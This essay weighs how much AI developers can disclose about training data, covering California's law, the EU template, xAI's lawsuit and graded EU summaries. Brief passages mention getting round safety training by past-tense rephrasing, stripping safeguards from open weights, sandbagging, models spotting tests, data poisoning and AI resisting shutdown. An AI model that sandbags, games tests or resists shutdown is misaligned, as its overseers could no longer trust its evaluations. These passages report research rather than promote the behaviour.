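# Designing training data disclosures that inform safety analysis without revealing trade secrets

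## Training data, trade secrets and the questions safety analysts ask

A training data disclosure is a developer's statement about the text, code and other material used to train its AI model. Disclosures range from a single sentence to the release of the whole dataset, but most developers of leading models give only a brief description. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) reports that OpenAI said GPT-4's training data came from "a variety of licensed, created, and publicly-available data sources" and gave no breakdown.

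The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, lists intellectual property, competitive advantage and model security as reasons developers have for withholding information about their training data. It adds that withholding this information can also hide bad practice, such as training on unlicensed work, and makes a model's safety harder for outsiders to judge, because the training data strongly shapes what the model does. The dispute is over whether some set of facts about the data could help outsiders judge safety without helping rivals.

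### How developers train a language model

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next token in a text. A token is the unit the model reads, about three quarters of an English word. Training has three stages. In pretraining, the developer trains the model on a very large and varied body of text, which teaches it language and general knowledge. Midtraining continues on a smaller, selected set with a lot of mathematics, code and worked reasoning. Post-training then uses example conversations and feedback on the model's own answers to turn the model into an assistant.

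*OctoThinker* (2025) notes that the field has no agreed definition of midtraining and that the term reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) counts any phase between pretraining and posttraining, typically one in which the developer mixes specialised material with general text. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* that its purpose is to strengthen particular skills without losing general ones. The lack of an agreed definition complicates disclosure because a figure for "pretraining data" may or may not include midtraining data.

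Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good worked example because the institute published all of its data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) reports 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the smaller model's midtraining at 150 billion tokens, including a phase on long documents, and its post-training at 45 billion. Pretraining therefore accounts for about 97 percent of the tokens and post-training for less than 1 percent.

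The domain mixture is the share of tokens that comes from each kind of source. For Olmo 3's pretraining it looks like this:

| Source | Tokens available | Tokens used | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Code from GitHub | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.89% |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.56% |
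| Papers in LaTeX format | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.86% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |

The middle columns show that a training mixture reflects the team's choices and not just the data available. The team used little more than half of its web text, but repeated its code about three times over and its mathematical pages more than four times.

Earlier filtering determines much of what a model trains on. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion web documents. Simple rules against spam, adult sites, repetitive text and languages other than English removed 84.6 percent of them (the filter rate). Removing duplicates then cut the remainder by three quarters. A classifier scored the remaining pages for quality, and the team dropped low-scoring pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times.

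Some training text is synthetic, meaning that another model wrote or rewrote it. More than half of Olmo 3's main midtraining set is labeled synthetic, including multiple-choice questions that a smaller OpenAI model made from Reddit threads.

Even small amounts of such material can have a large effect. The Olmo team generated 1.14 billion tokens of synthetic problems and solutions, modelled on the practice questions of a well-known mathematics benchmark, and briefly trained a partly trained model on an equal mix of these tokens and web text. The model's score on that benchmark rose by 13.2 points. The synthetic tokens equal about 0.02 percent of the pretraining total, so they would not show up in a disclosure that covered only pretraining or combined the training stages.

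### What safety analysts want to predict

Analysts outside the company want to predict what dangerous knowledge a model contains, how it tends to act, and which way its values lean. Evaluators test the finished model for all three, but the tests fall short in different ways for each.

An analyst concerned about hazardous knowledge, meaning knowledge that would help someone cause serious harm, might ask whether the model could explain how to grow a dangerous virus if a user got past its refusals. A refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get round safety training. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who holds the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can also remove its safeguards cheaply. Testing for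 the knowledge itself may mean coaxing the model through steps of weapons work. Even then, the model may score below its real ability, a behaviour called sandbagging that researchers have observed in experiments. Filtering out the relevant papers before pretraining would give analysts a different kind of evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, and Bengio and colleagues cite work in which filtering did keep models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats.

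A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way, such as deceiving people or accepting shutdown. An analyst might ask whether the model would let an operator switch it off halfway through a long task if nothing suggested a test. This is hard to test because, according to Bengio and colleagues, models have become better at telling tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere. It is less clear which facts about the training data would help. Two candidates are the amount of text about AI systems that resist their makers and the kind of behaviour that post-training rewarded.

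Analysts also ask about value-relevant biases, which are consistent leans in a model's political, cultural or moral judgements. They might ask whether a model treats one side's arguments about abortion as weaker, and whether that changes when the user writes in Polish. A test can cover only a few of the topics, languages and phrasings that millions of users will try. Benchmarks can also miss a change in behaviour. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. The share of each language in the training data and the rate at which filters remove text look relevant to value-relevant biases. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) cite an audit of C4,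 a widely used web dataset, which found that its filters had removed a disproportionate amount of text associated with minorities.

Data statistics are not necessarily better than tests. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, because a developer can give some examples extra weight or correct a bias later in training. Zingg and colleagues warn that a few poisoned documents can plant a hidden behaviour in a model. A few documents among billions would not change any published share of the data. Data statistics are attractive because they fail in different ways from tests. A model can underperform on a test, but it cannot change a count of the tokens in its training set. The developer can still misstate the count, and Shen and colleagues consider such statements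 extremely hard to check from the trained model alone.

### Two kinds of secret

A trade secret is information that is worth money because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. *Frequently Asked Questions*, by the United Nations intellectual property agency WIPO, gives confidentiality agreements with employees and business partners as an example of such steps. The U.S. Code (2021) includes "compilations" among the things that can qualify, which matters for training data because the selection and proportions of a dataset can be secret even if every page in it is public.

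The definition also has limits. Under the Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for American juries, information is not secret if someone who could profit from it can readily work it out by proper means. According to WIPO's *Protecting trade secrets*, European law likewise excludes what people who normally deal with that kind of information already know. A practice that every data engineer follows is therefore not a trade secret, even if the public has barely heard of it. Information also permanently loses its secrecy once it is published.

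In arguments about training data, "trade secret" can mean two different things. The first is what a particular supplier provided. A publisher that licenses its archive to a developer may want to hide the price, the terms or the size of the archive, and the developer may want to keep rivals from learning that the archive was for sale. Shen and colleagues note that deals for exclusive access to data have begun to appear, and Zingg and colleagues think holders of proprietary data are unlikely to let anyone publish it. Even transparency advocates make allowances for this kind of secret. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard that Stanford University publishes, gives a developer credit on the question of payment if the developer says its contract forbids an answer.

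The other is the developer's own mixture, meaning how much of each kind of text it uses, how it filters the text, how often it repeats it and at which stage of training. This knowledge costs money to produce. To find Olmo 3's mixture, Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models, each on a different blend, and fitted equations to predict how well a model trained on a given blend would do on each task. They then searched for the blend with the best predicted average. Their rule of thumb was five tiny models per domain, so a search over 24 web topics takes about 120 models, and they went through three rounds. For the mathematical part of midtraining alone, they compared 25 candidate datasets in 80 trial runs. A rival that could read the mixture in a table would avoid much of that work.

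Statistical offices have long dealt with the supplier's problem. A census office publishes an industry's total sales but hides each firm's sales, using methods known as disclosure control. The same methods could hide one publisher's archive inside a total for news. But they are designed to protect the firms or people whose figures make up the totals, and the developer's mixture is the totals themselves, so a table can fully protect every supplier's confidential information and still reveal the mixture. To protect the mixture, the developer has to make the table coarser, blur its figures or leave rows out, and each of these also removes information from the analyst's view.

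A single figure can reveal both the developer's secret and a data supplier's. If one company supplied nearly all of a model's medical text, for example, the medical share shows how much medical text the developer chose to use and roughly how much that company contributed.

### Forms of disclosure

Shen and colleagues sort disclosures into two broad levels, documentation and access. Documentation describes the dataset's contents and its supply chain, meaning the vendors, licences, contracts and paid workers behind it. Access lets an outsider check the data itself through membership queries (asking whether a given document is in the training set), through samples, or in full.

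Their scheme files summary statistics, such as the number of training examples, under documentation. For present purposes the aggregate table deserves a row of its own, between prose and data. It consists of counts, shares and filter rates computed over a whole dataset or a large part of one. The forms expose the two kinds of secret very unevenly:

| Form | What an outsider gets | Supplier's secret | Developer's mixture |
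|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative summary | Kinds of source, in words | Mostly safe | Mostly safe |
| Supply-chain documentation | Vendors, licences, contracts, pay | Exposed | Mostly safe |
| Aggregate table | Counts, shares, filter rates | Exposed where one supplier dominates a row | Depends on how fine the rows are |
| Membership queries | Yes or no for a given document | Exposed piece by piece | Open to estimation with enough queries |
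| Samples | Some of the documents | Partly exposed | Roughly exposed, if the sample is random |
| Full access | Everything | Exposed | Exposed |

How much a data table reveals depends heavily on how finely its rows divide the data. For the first Llama models, Meta named seven sources and gave their shares: 67 percent from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, 15 percent from C4, 4.5 percent each from GitHub, Wikipedia and books, and smaller amounts from two others. For Llama 2, it described only a new mix of publicly available sources. For Llama 3.1, it gave shares again, but only for four broad categories: 50 percent general knowledge, 25 percent mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent code and 8 percent multilingual text. The Olmo team sorted its web text much more finely, into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality. A table showing how many times the team repeated the text in each of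 the 480 combinations would come close to a recipe for the web portion.

Aggregate tables with useful detail are rare. Islam and Zaman checked the documentation of 41 releases of models with downloadable weights against criteria from the Stanford index. They found an adequate figure for the size of the pretraining data in 37 cases, an adequate breakdown by domain in three and one by language in two. The domain criterion requires shares to only one significant figure, yet Llama 3.1's four broad categories did not meet it.

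Views on what developers should publish fall into roughly four camps. The first favours short public summaries, which California and the European Union now require and which the developer xAI has fought in court as a threat to its trade secrets. The second wants full openness, including the data itself. The third would keep the data out of public view and give auditors or regulators confidential access. The fourth would publish statistics after protecting them with the methods census offices use. The camps disagree partly about facts. If aggregate figures predict little about a model's knowledge, dispositions or biases, publishing protected statistics adds little to a short summary. If those figures would save a competitor months of experiments, full openness harms the developer and confidential access looks better. And if a determined rival can work out the original numbers from the protected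 statistics, the census methods offer less protection than they seem to.

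## The case for short public summaries

Developers who favour short summaries argue that a good training dataset is expensive to design but cheap to copy. A company pays for many trial runs to learn which sources help a model, in what proportions and after what cleaning. If it publishes those findings, competitors can use them for free, and no later court order can make them secret again.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, gives the fullest statement of this case in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which it filed to stop California from enforcing its training data law. xAI claims trade secrets in the sources of its data, the sizes of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them. For sources, it gives the example of a model for legal work. Many developers would use court websites, but some might also use Justia, a legal information site,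 or the Government Publishing Office, and a rival that learned this could collect the same documents. xAI argues that dataset sizes would show the rival where its own data fell short, and that cleaning methods would show which data xAI thinks most useful.

The legal example is weak, since most engineers could think of both sites. xAI's argument about its data blend is stronger. The company says competitors would find it extremely valuable to know how it balances public with non-public data, or text with images and audio. A single Olmo search over web topics took roughly 120 trial models, which supports this claim.

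xAI adds that nobody except competitors would gain from publication. Consumers want to know how well a model works, it argues, and it already publishes test results, including tests for political bias. But consumers and competitors are not the only readers. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, points out that researchers could use information about sources to judge whether someone might have poisoned the data, or whether test questions had leaked into it.

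A better argument for short summaries than the one about consumers is that a government can ask for more detail later, but it cannot undo the release of a detailed table that turns out to help rivals more than analysts.

### What trade secret law protects

US federal law and Californian law define a trade secret in much the same way. The information must have economic value because it is secret, and its owner must make reasonable efforts to keep it secret. By its own account, xAI easily meets the second condition, since its staff sign confidentiality terms and can open only the datasets their work requires, and the company simulates security breaches. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 sets the same conditions and covers information that is secret in the "precise configuration and assembly of its components", so a mixture of public ingredients can qualify there too.

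The level of detail affects the first condition. Hattingh notes that companies can more easily claim secrecy for "nuts and bolts" information, such as a recipe, than for general descriptions, which reveal less.

The law can require a company to disclose even a genuine trade secret. In the United States, such requirements are subject to the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The leading Supreme Court case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). To sell its pesticides, Monsanto had given test data on them to the Environmental Protection Agency, and it objected to a law that let the agency disclose the data and use them when judging competitors' products. The Court held that a trade secret can be property. Disclosure destroys this kind of property because the right to exclude others is central to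 it.

Developers cite that part of the ruling, but the rest of it helps governments. The Court saw a possible taking only in data that Monsanto submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised confidentiality. It saw none in later submissions because Monsanto knew the terms and chose to apply anyway.

xAI makes two arguments from this case. One is that California's law is a "per se" taking, an outright appropriation like seizing land for a road. Hattingh knows of no company that has ever won such a claim over trade secrets. The other is that the law is a regulatory taking, meaning a rule that damages property so badly that the state must pay. For this a court weighs the economic harm, the character of the government's action and whether the owner had a reasonable expectation, when it invested, that the law would protect its property. xAI says it did, because it began building models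 in early 2023 and legislators introduced the bill only in January 2024.

### California's twelve items

California's governor signed the law, Assembly Bill 2013, in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems that Californians can use and that developers released since the start of 2022. Each developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its website. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, lists the required topics from the court's order, and xAI's motion shows which of them the company regards as secret:

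| What the developer must state | xAI's position |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Trade secret |
| How the datasets serve the system's purpose | Trade secret |
| Number of data points, for which ranges are allowed | Trade secret |
| Types of data points | Trade secret |
| Whether the data include copyrighted or similar material, or are in the public domain | Secret if the state wants more than yes or no |
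| Whether the developer bought or licensed the data | Trade secret |
| Whether the data include personal information | Secret if the state wants more than yes or no |
| Whether they include aggregate consumer information | Secret if the state wants more than yes or no |
| Any cleaning, processing or other modification | Secret if the state wants more than yes or no |
| Period of collection | No specific objection |
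| Dates of first use in development | No specific objection |
| Whether the developer used synthetic data | Secret if the state wants more than yes or no |

California's law protects trade secrets by requiring little detail, although it has no exemption for them. Developers do not have to give a domain mixture, a filter rate or a breakdown by training stage. A developer can disclose that it filters its text without describing the filter. The law exempts only systems used solely for security, for operating aircraft or for national defence.

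The first item is the hardest for a developer to answer vaguely, because it calls for the sources or owners of the data. If a company has quietly licensed an archive, the owner's name is the secret. The law thus puts more pressure on developers to reveal their suppliers than to reveal their data mixture. In its motion, xAI likewise focuses mostly on sources that rivals lack and discusses the mixture only briefly.

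### The European template

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (24 July 2025) includes the form they must fill in. The Act's preamble says that the summary should be "generally comprehensive" instead of "technically detailed" and should take account of trade secrets. The Commission says it used this guidance to decide, item by item, what to leave out.

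Size is the clearest case, because developers can report it in broad bands. For text, the developer ticks one of three: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The developer may instead give an approximate size in another unit. The middle band spans a factor of 10,000, so Olmo 3, with about 6 trillion tokens, would fall in the same band as a model trained on 2 billion. The bands for images are under 1 million, 1 million to 1 billion, and more than 1 billion. Those for audio and video are under 10,000 hours, 10,000 to 1 million hours, and more than 1 million hours. Each figure combines pretraining with all later stages. The Commission explicitly states that it does not require the exact mix of sources.

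The duties then vary by kind of source:

| Kind of source | What the developer publishes | What it can keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names and links for the large ones, a general description of the rest | The size of each |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has any, and the medium (text, images and so on) | Licensors, prices and amounts |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description | Names that are not public |
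| Web pages the developer scraped | Crawlers, dates, types of site and the top domains | The amount from each domain |
| User data | Whether it used any, and from which services | Amounts |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it | Amounts and methods |

A public dataset is "large" if it exceeds 3 percent of the public data of the same medium that the developer used. The Commission asks for more detail about large public datasets because anyone can already download them.

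For scraped pages, the developer must list the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content scraped. Small companies list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A developer that scraped 10 million domains would therefore name a million of them, but the list would reveal little about proportions because it wouldn't give the amount taken from each. The rule also doesn't cover archives that someone else compiled. Under the template, Meta would have had to name Common Crawl, the main source for its first Llama models, and outline how it selected pages, but not list the domains in the archive.

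Developers have to disclose the least about licensed data. The Commission's reason is that the rightsholders signed the contracts and so already know about the use. That makes sense if the aim is to help copyright holders enforce their rights, which is the Act's main stated purpose, but safety analysts learn almost nothing from it. A developer that licensed a large archive of virology papers would have to report in that part of the form only that it had licensed text.

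The section on data processing has a similar gap. Developers must describe in general terms how they remove illegal content, such as terrorist material, but need not reveal internal business practices. The Commission also excludes "data selection practices", such as those meant to make the model more capable, which protects the quality filters that developers guard most closely. But papers on growing viruses are usually legal, so developers do not have to say whether they removed them. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supports the Californian law, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against misuse for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Developers answering California's question about data cleaning might at least mention such removals briefly, while on the European form they would have to volunteer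 the information.

### *X.AI v. Bonta*

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. The next day it posted a short disclosure that, by its own account, gave away no trade secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries as well. On 16 January 2026 xAI asked the court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped the state from enforcing the law while the case went on. It feared that California would find its disclosure too thin and demand more.

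Besides the takings claim, xAI argued that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to publish facts it would rather keep private. It said the legislature wanted to expose bias in datasets and so influence model outputs. It also called the law unconstitutionally vague because the text does not define "dataset" or make clear whether a high-level summary means 100 words or 100 pages. According to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026), California replied that the law does not require companies to disclose trade secrets.

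Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on 4 March 2026. He first rejected the state's argument that xAI had no standing to sue. California had declined to rule out enforcing the law against the company, so the threat of enforcement was real enough for xAI to sue.

On the takings claim, the judge accepted that "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets" (order quoted in Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026, *Trade Secrets 2026*). But he found xAI's pleading "generalized" and "abstract". The company had written about the AI industry and said little about itself. PPC Land reports that xAI conceded in its complaint that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use". It did not allege that it had datasets nobody else had, that its datasets were notably larger or smaller than its competitors', or that its cleaning methods were unusual. In the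 Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, a company that claims a trade secret must describe it precisely enough to separate it from what the field already knows.

xAI came closer on speech. The judge thought the law probably regulates commercial speech, since it gives people facts that help them choose between products. The state then has to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. xAI's claim that no consumer could learn anything useful from facts about training data strained credulity, in the judge's view. Whether the law goes further than necessary was less clear on the evidence so far. He concluded that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning on this claim, which falls short of the likelihood that an injunction requires.

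The vagueness claim failed for the time being too. xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit's court of appeals on 17 March. In its opening brief, as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports, it called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom". California answered on 15 July that the required disclosures are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). A week later several groups filed briefs on the state's side. One came from Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit, together with 28 scholars and civil society groups. They compare the summary to the ingredient label on food and note that xAI's own lawyers likened training data to ingredients at the February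 hearing. The comparison helps both sides, since a label names the ingredients while the company keeps the recipe. In summer 2026 the parties and their supporters were still filing briefs, and CAIDP expected a ruling before the end of the year.

### A sharper complaint or a more demanding law

xAI could answer the judge's main objection to its takings claim by naming a dataset that no competitor holds, or by describing a cleaning method and what it cost to develop. It would not have to do so in public. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, which xAI itself cites, the court issued a protective order to keep training data confidential.

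But the more specific a secret is, the harder it is to connect to a high-level summary. If xAI proved that it had an original filter for finding good mathematical text, Assembly Bill 2013 would still let it write only that it filters text for quality, and the filter would remain secret. Hattingh makes the same point about how a developer divides its data between pretraining and post-training, which the law does not require it to disclose. Hattingh argues that to establish a per se taking, xAI would have to show that the law exposes the secret itself and not just clues to it.

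Clues to a trade secret may count for more in a regulatory takings claim. xAI cites *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a 2002 ruling in which a federal appeals court gave weight to how much easier a state's disclosure rules would make it to reverse engineer trade secrets. A developer could bring evidence that rivals can combine several vague answers into a precise one. A developer with a secret data source would have an even stronger case, because California asks for sources directly. xAI's claim about sources has the best chance of any in its motion if the company can name an archive that its competitors don't know about.

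A law that required domain shares and filter rates would be harder for the state to defend, because a developer could easily show that a detailed table of its mixture was specific and valuable. The state would have to rely on other defences. If the law applied only to future models, the state could argue that developers knew the terms before they invested, as Monsanto did after 1978. California weakened this defence by applying its law back to 2022. The state could also argue that the law's purpose is important enough to justify disclosure. Hattingh expects laws aimed at catastrophic risks, such as California's SB 53, to withstand these challenges better because the public interest is greater. But those laws exempt trade secrets, and a law that required the mixture could not do the same without letting developers withhold it.

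More detail would also make it harder for the state to defend the law against a free speech challenge, because Judge Bernal left open whether even the present summary goes further than necessary. The law may also change, because the drug industry's trade association, PhRMA (2026), has asked the Supreme Court to review a Ninth Circuit ruling on an Oregon drug pricing law. According to Bloomberg Law's *Pharma Group Tells Justices Oregon Law Threatens Trade Secrets* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held that drugmakers in a highly regulated industry cannot expect their secrets to stay confidential. *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* (Moreno, 2026) reports that on 22 June 2026 the justices asked the federal government for its view on whether to hear the case. A win for the drugmakers would make it harder for states to defend any kind of detailed disclosure.

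Starting with short summaries leaves room to require more detail later only if developers don't come to rely on the limited requirements. Hattingh warns that trade secret claims grow stronger once companies have built their strategies around settled expectations. A legislature that wants to start with summaries but may require more later would do well to say so in the first law.

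## The case for fuller public disclosure

In 2024, before the European Commission wrote its disclosure form, the think tank Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation drafted one that asked for precise figures on the size and composition of the datasets. The Commission adopted their categories of data source but asked only for broad ranges instead of precise figures. Open Future criticizes this choice in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*.

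Some model makers go much further and publish the training data itself. The Allen Institute does this for Olmo, the Swiss AI Initiative (a public research programme) for Apertus, and the French company Pleias for its small models. Supporters of a better inventory argue mainly that it would give away very little, while supporters of open data argue that no form, however long, can cover everything researchers will later need to ask.

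### An inventory of the same web

Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) calls it an open secret that developers pretrain on essentially the same data, which is all the public text they can get. If that is right, developers who filled in the European form properly would list nearly the same top domains and learn little from each other's lists. In its complaint against California, xAI concedes that many AI companies use overlapping datasets, which supports the argument.

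Outsiders can't check the claim until developers publish those lists. Even if it is true, it concerns only the raw material. The Olmo team's filters removed most of its web documents, and two companies that start from the same pages can end up training on very different text. An inventory would reveal little about that selection, so publishing one would do a developer little harm but would also give a safety analyst little information. If every laboratory lists the same domains, an analyst cannot use the lists to explain why one model is better at virology than another.

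Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) argues that developers should have to justify secrecy separately for each category of information. It was responding to a technology trade association that wanted developers' secrets "safeguarded at all costs". A developer would have to show that the information meets the definition of a trade secret in the EU's Trade Secrets Directive. Public datasets and open-source cleaning tools would not meet it, because anyone can download them. If the information did qualify, regulators would weigh secrecy against the public interest, and the Directive allows EU or national law to require disclosure on that ground.

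Open Future also doubts that a competitor could do much with high-level figures on a dataset's composition "without additional context". This is the weakest step in its case, because developers pay for many trial runs to find the right proportions of each kind of data, and a rival would presumably benefit from knowing them even without an explanation.

### Questions nobody thought to ask

In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues discovered that the filters used to create the C4 dataset had removed a disproportionate amount of text associated with minorities. Researchers know this only because anyone can download the dataset. Islam and Zaman report that Dodge's team also found questions from benchmarks used to test models, as well as text from unexpected sources.

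The developers of the C4 dataset had described their filters, including one that dropped any page containing a word from a list of obscene terms. Researchers couldn't tell from that harmless-sounding description whose writing the filter had removed. They needed the pages themselves, including the discarded ones. So even a full release of the training data can fall short if the developer doesn't also keep and publish what it discarded.

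A similar audit of multilingual web datasets, by Julia Kreutzer and colleagues (2022), found poor-quality text and text labelled as the wrong language. A table of language shares would have repeated the labelling errors, because it counts tokens by the language that software assigned to them. Open data also allows experiments. Researchers have trained models on datasets with and without duplicate passages and found that removing the duplicates makes a model reproduce less of its training text. Outside researchers can't run that experiment on data a company keeps private.

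Disclosing a dataset's contents may not be enough. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that outsiders also need to know why a developer chose its data. For example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own web crawlers, and the public does not know how these crawlers find and prioritize pages. Orr cites research in which such choices overrepresented older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites. An analyst studying cultural bias would want to know the cause of that skew, which a list of domains would not reveal.

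Fully open projects come closest to meeting Orr's demand. The Olmo team published its processing code and described the trials behind its data mixture. But Orr also warns that documentation usually turns a messy series of decisions into a tidy story after the fact. This could happen in open projects too, since they also write their reports afterwards.

### Grades for the European summaries

Most developers of leading models publish neither data nor detailed inventories, so the public has to rely on the summaries that the law requires. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin collects and grades the European ones. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the method, which consists of 242 checks. The transparency grade covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the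 usefulness grade covers whether its intended audience can find, understand and act on it.

In January 2026 the three researchers found only five summaries, none of them from a leading developer. On 2 August the Commission gained the power to enforce the rule, and within days the count had reached 39. By early December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that, in the lab's preliminary judgement, needed one and had none. Some of the 46 may be exempt. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the lab notes that Sol would not need one if it were only a modest modification of Luna.

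The lab had graded 64 of the 80, including these:

| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Hugging Face, SmolLM3 | B+ | B+ |
| Aleph Alpha, Kolibri-1 | A+ | C+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | C | C |
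| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | D | F |

No summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI scored above C+ on either measure.

The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes problems with the summaries the lab had read by August. Most developers named Common Crawl as a source but not which of its periodic editions they had used, so nobody could look up which pages were included. No developer named the sites it had crawled, although the form asks for the top domains. Reddit had sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but Anthropic's summary still gave no information about the domains it had scraped.

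The wording was often vague. Anthropic wrote that "some data was collected up to" a certain date, which leaves unclear when it collected the rest. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a given method to filter illegal content, so a reader cannot tell whether it did. OpenAI's Californian disclosure is similarly vague. According to Orr, it lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data, but copyright holders cannot tell from it whether their work is included.

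These grades mostly reflect how useful a summary is to people who want to enforce their rights. Only 17 of the 242 checks concern data processing. A developer would mention a filter in that part of the form, but the questions there are about copyright and illegal content. So a developer could earn an A+ without revealing whether it had removed papers on growing viruses.

The lab also has to take the developers' answers on trust. Maynard's blog post on the same search, *eu ai act training transparency*, points out that nobody audits the summaries and that no official list of them exists. Google published its summary as a PDF, Microsoft as a "data summary card", and Hugging Face as an interactive widget, and Maynard had to extract the completed form from the widget's source code. *Recommendations* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) asks the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that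 enforces these rules, to host every summary on one website. It also asks for an online form that prompts developers for specific answers, with fixed fields for details such as the version and date.

The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with copyright rules and contacted developers that had not published the training data form. A company that ignores a formal request can expect a second one and then a fine. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its annual turnover for breaking the rules themselves. In early December the lab still described the investigation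 into the summaries as under way.

### One description and three questions

The technical documentation for Mistral Large 3, which Open Future reprints, is typical of what developers offered before enforcement began. Mistral wrote that it used a diverse set of text and images "encompassing multiple languages and geographies". The material came from the public internet, licensed private datasets, synthetic data that Mistral generated, and users' exchanges with products such as its chatbot Le Chat.

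Mistral's description of its training data does not help an analyst assess the model's hazardous knowledge. The public internet includes research papers on dangerous pathogens, and the licensed datasets might include more. Because the description does not list subjects, the analyst cannot estimate how much biology the model was trained on.

Mistral's disclosure is a little more helpful on dispositions. The analyst learns that the model was trained partly on machine-written text and partly on real conversations, and could ask whether it picked up habits from an earlier Mistral model. But Mistral gives no amounts and does not explain which answers it rewarded in post-training. The phrase about languages and geographies reveals little about value-relevant bias. It rules out a dataset in a single language, but a mixture of 99 percent English and 1 percent everything else would still fit the description.

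With Olmo 3, the same analyst could search the academic papers for methods of growing viruses, count the pages about AI systems that resist shutdown, and read the post-training examples. The analyst would then know what the model was trained on, but would still have to test what it learned from that data.

### Losses from one release to the next

Developers used to tell the public more about their training data. According to Open Future, OpenAI published the exact composition of GPT-3's training data but stopped doing so with GPT-4. Islam and Zaman looked for the same pattern in their audit of 41 releases. They gave each release one point for each of 24 pretraining indicators that its documentation satisfied. An OpenAI model scored the releases first, and both researchers then checked every score.

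The 27 open-weight releases, whose makers publish the weights but little of the data or code, averaged 5.19 points out of 24. The 14 fully open releases averaged 16.07. The best open-weight releases scored 10, and the worst fully open one scored 14. Part of the gap between the groups follows from the definitions, because releases earn points on some indicators for publishing data and code, which is also what makes them count as fully open.

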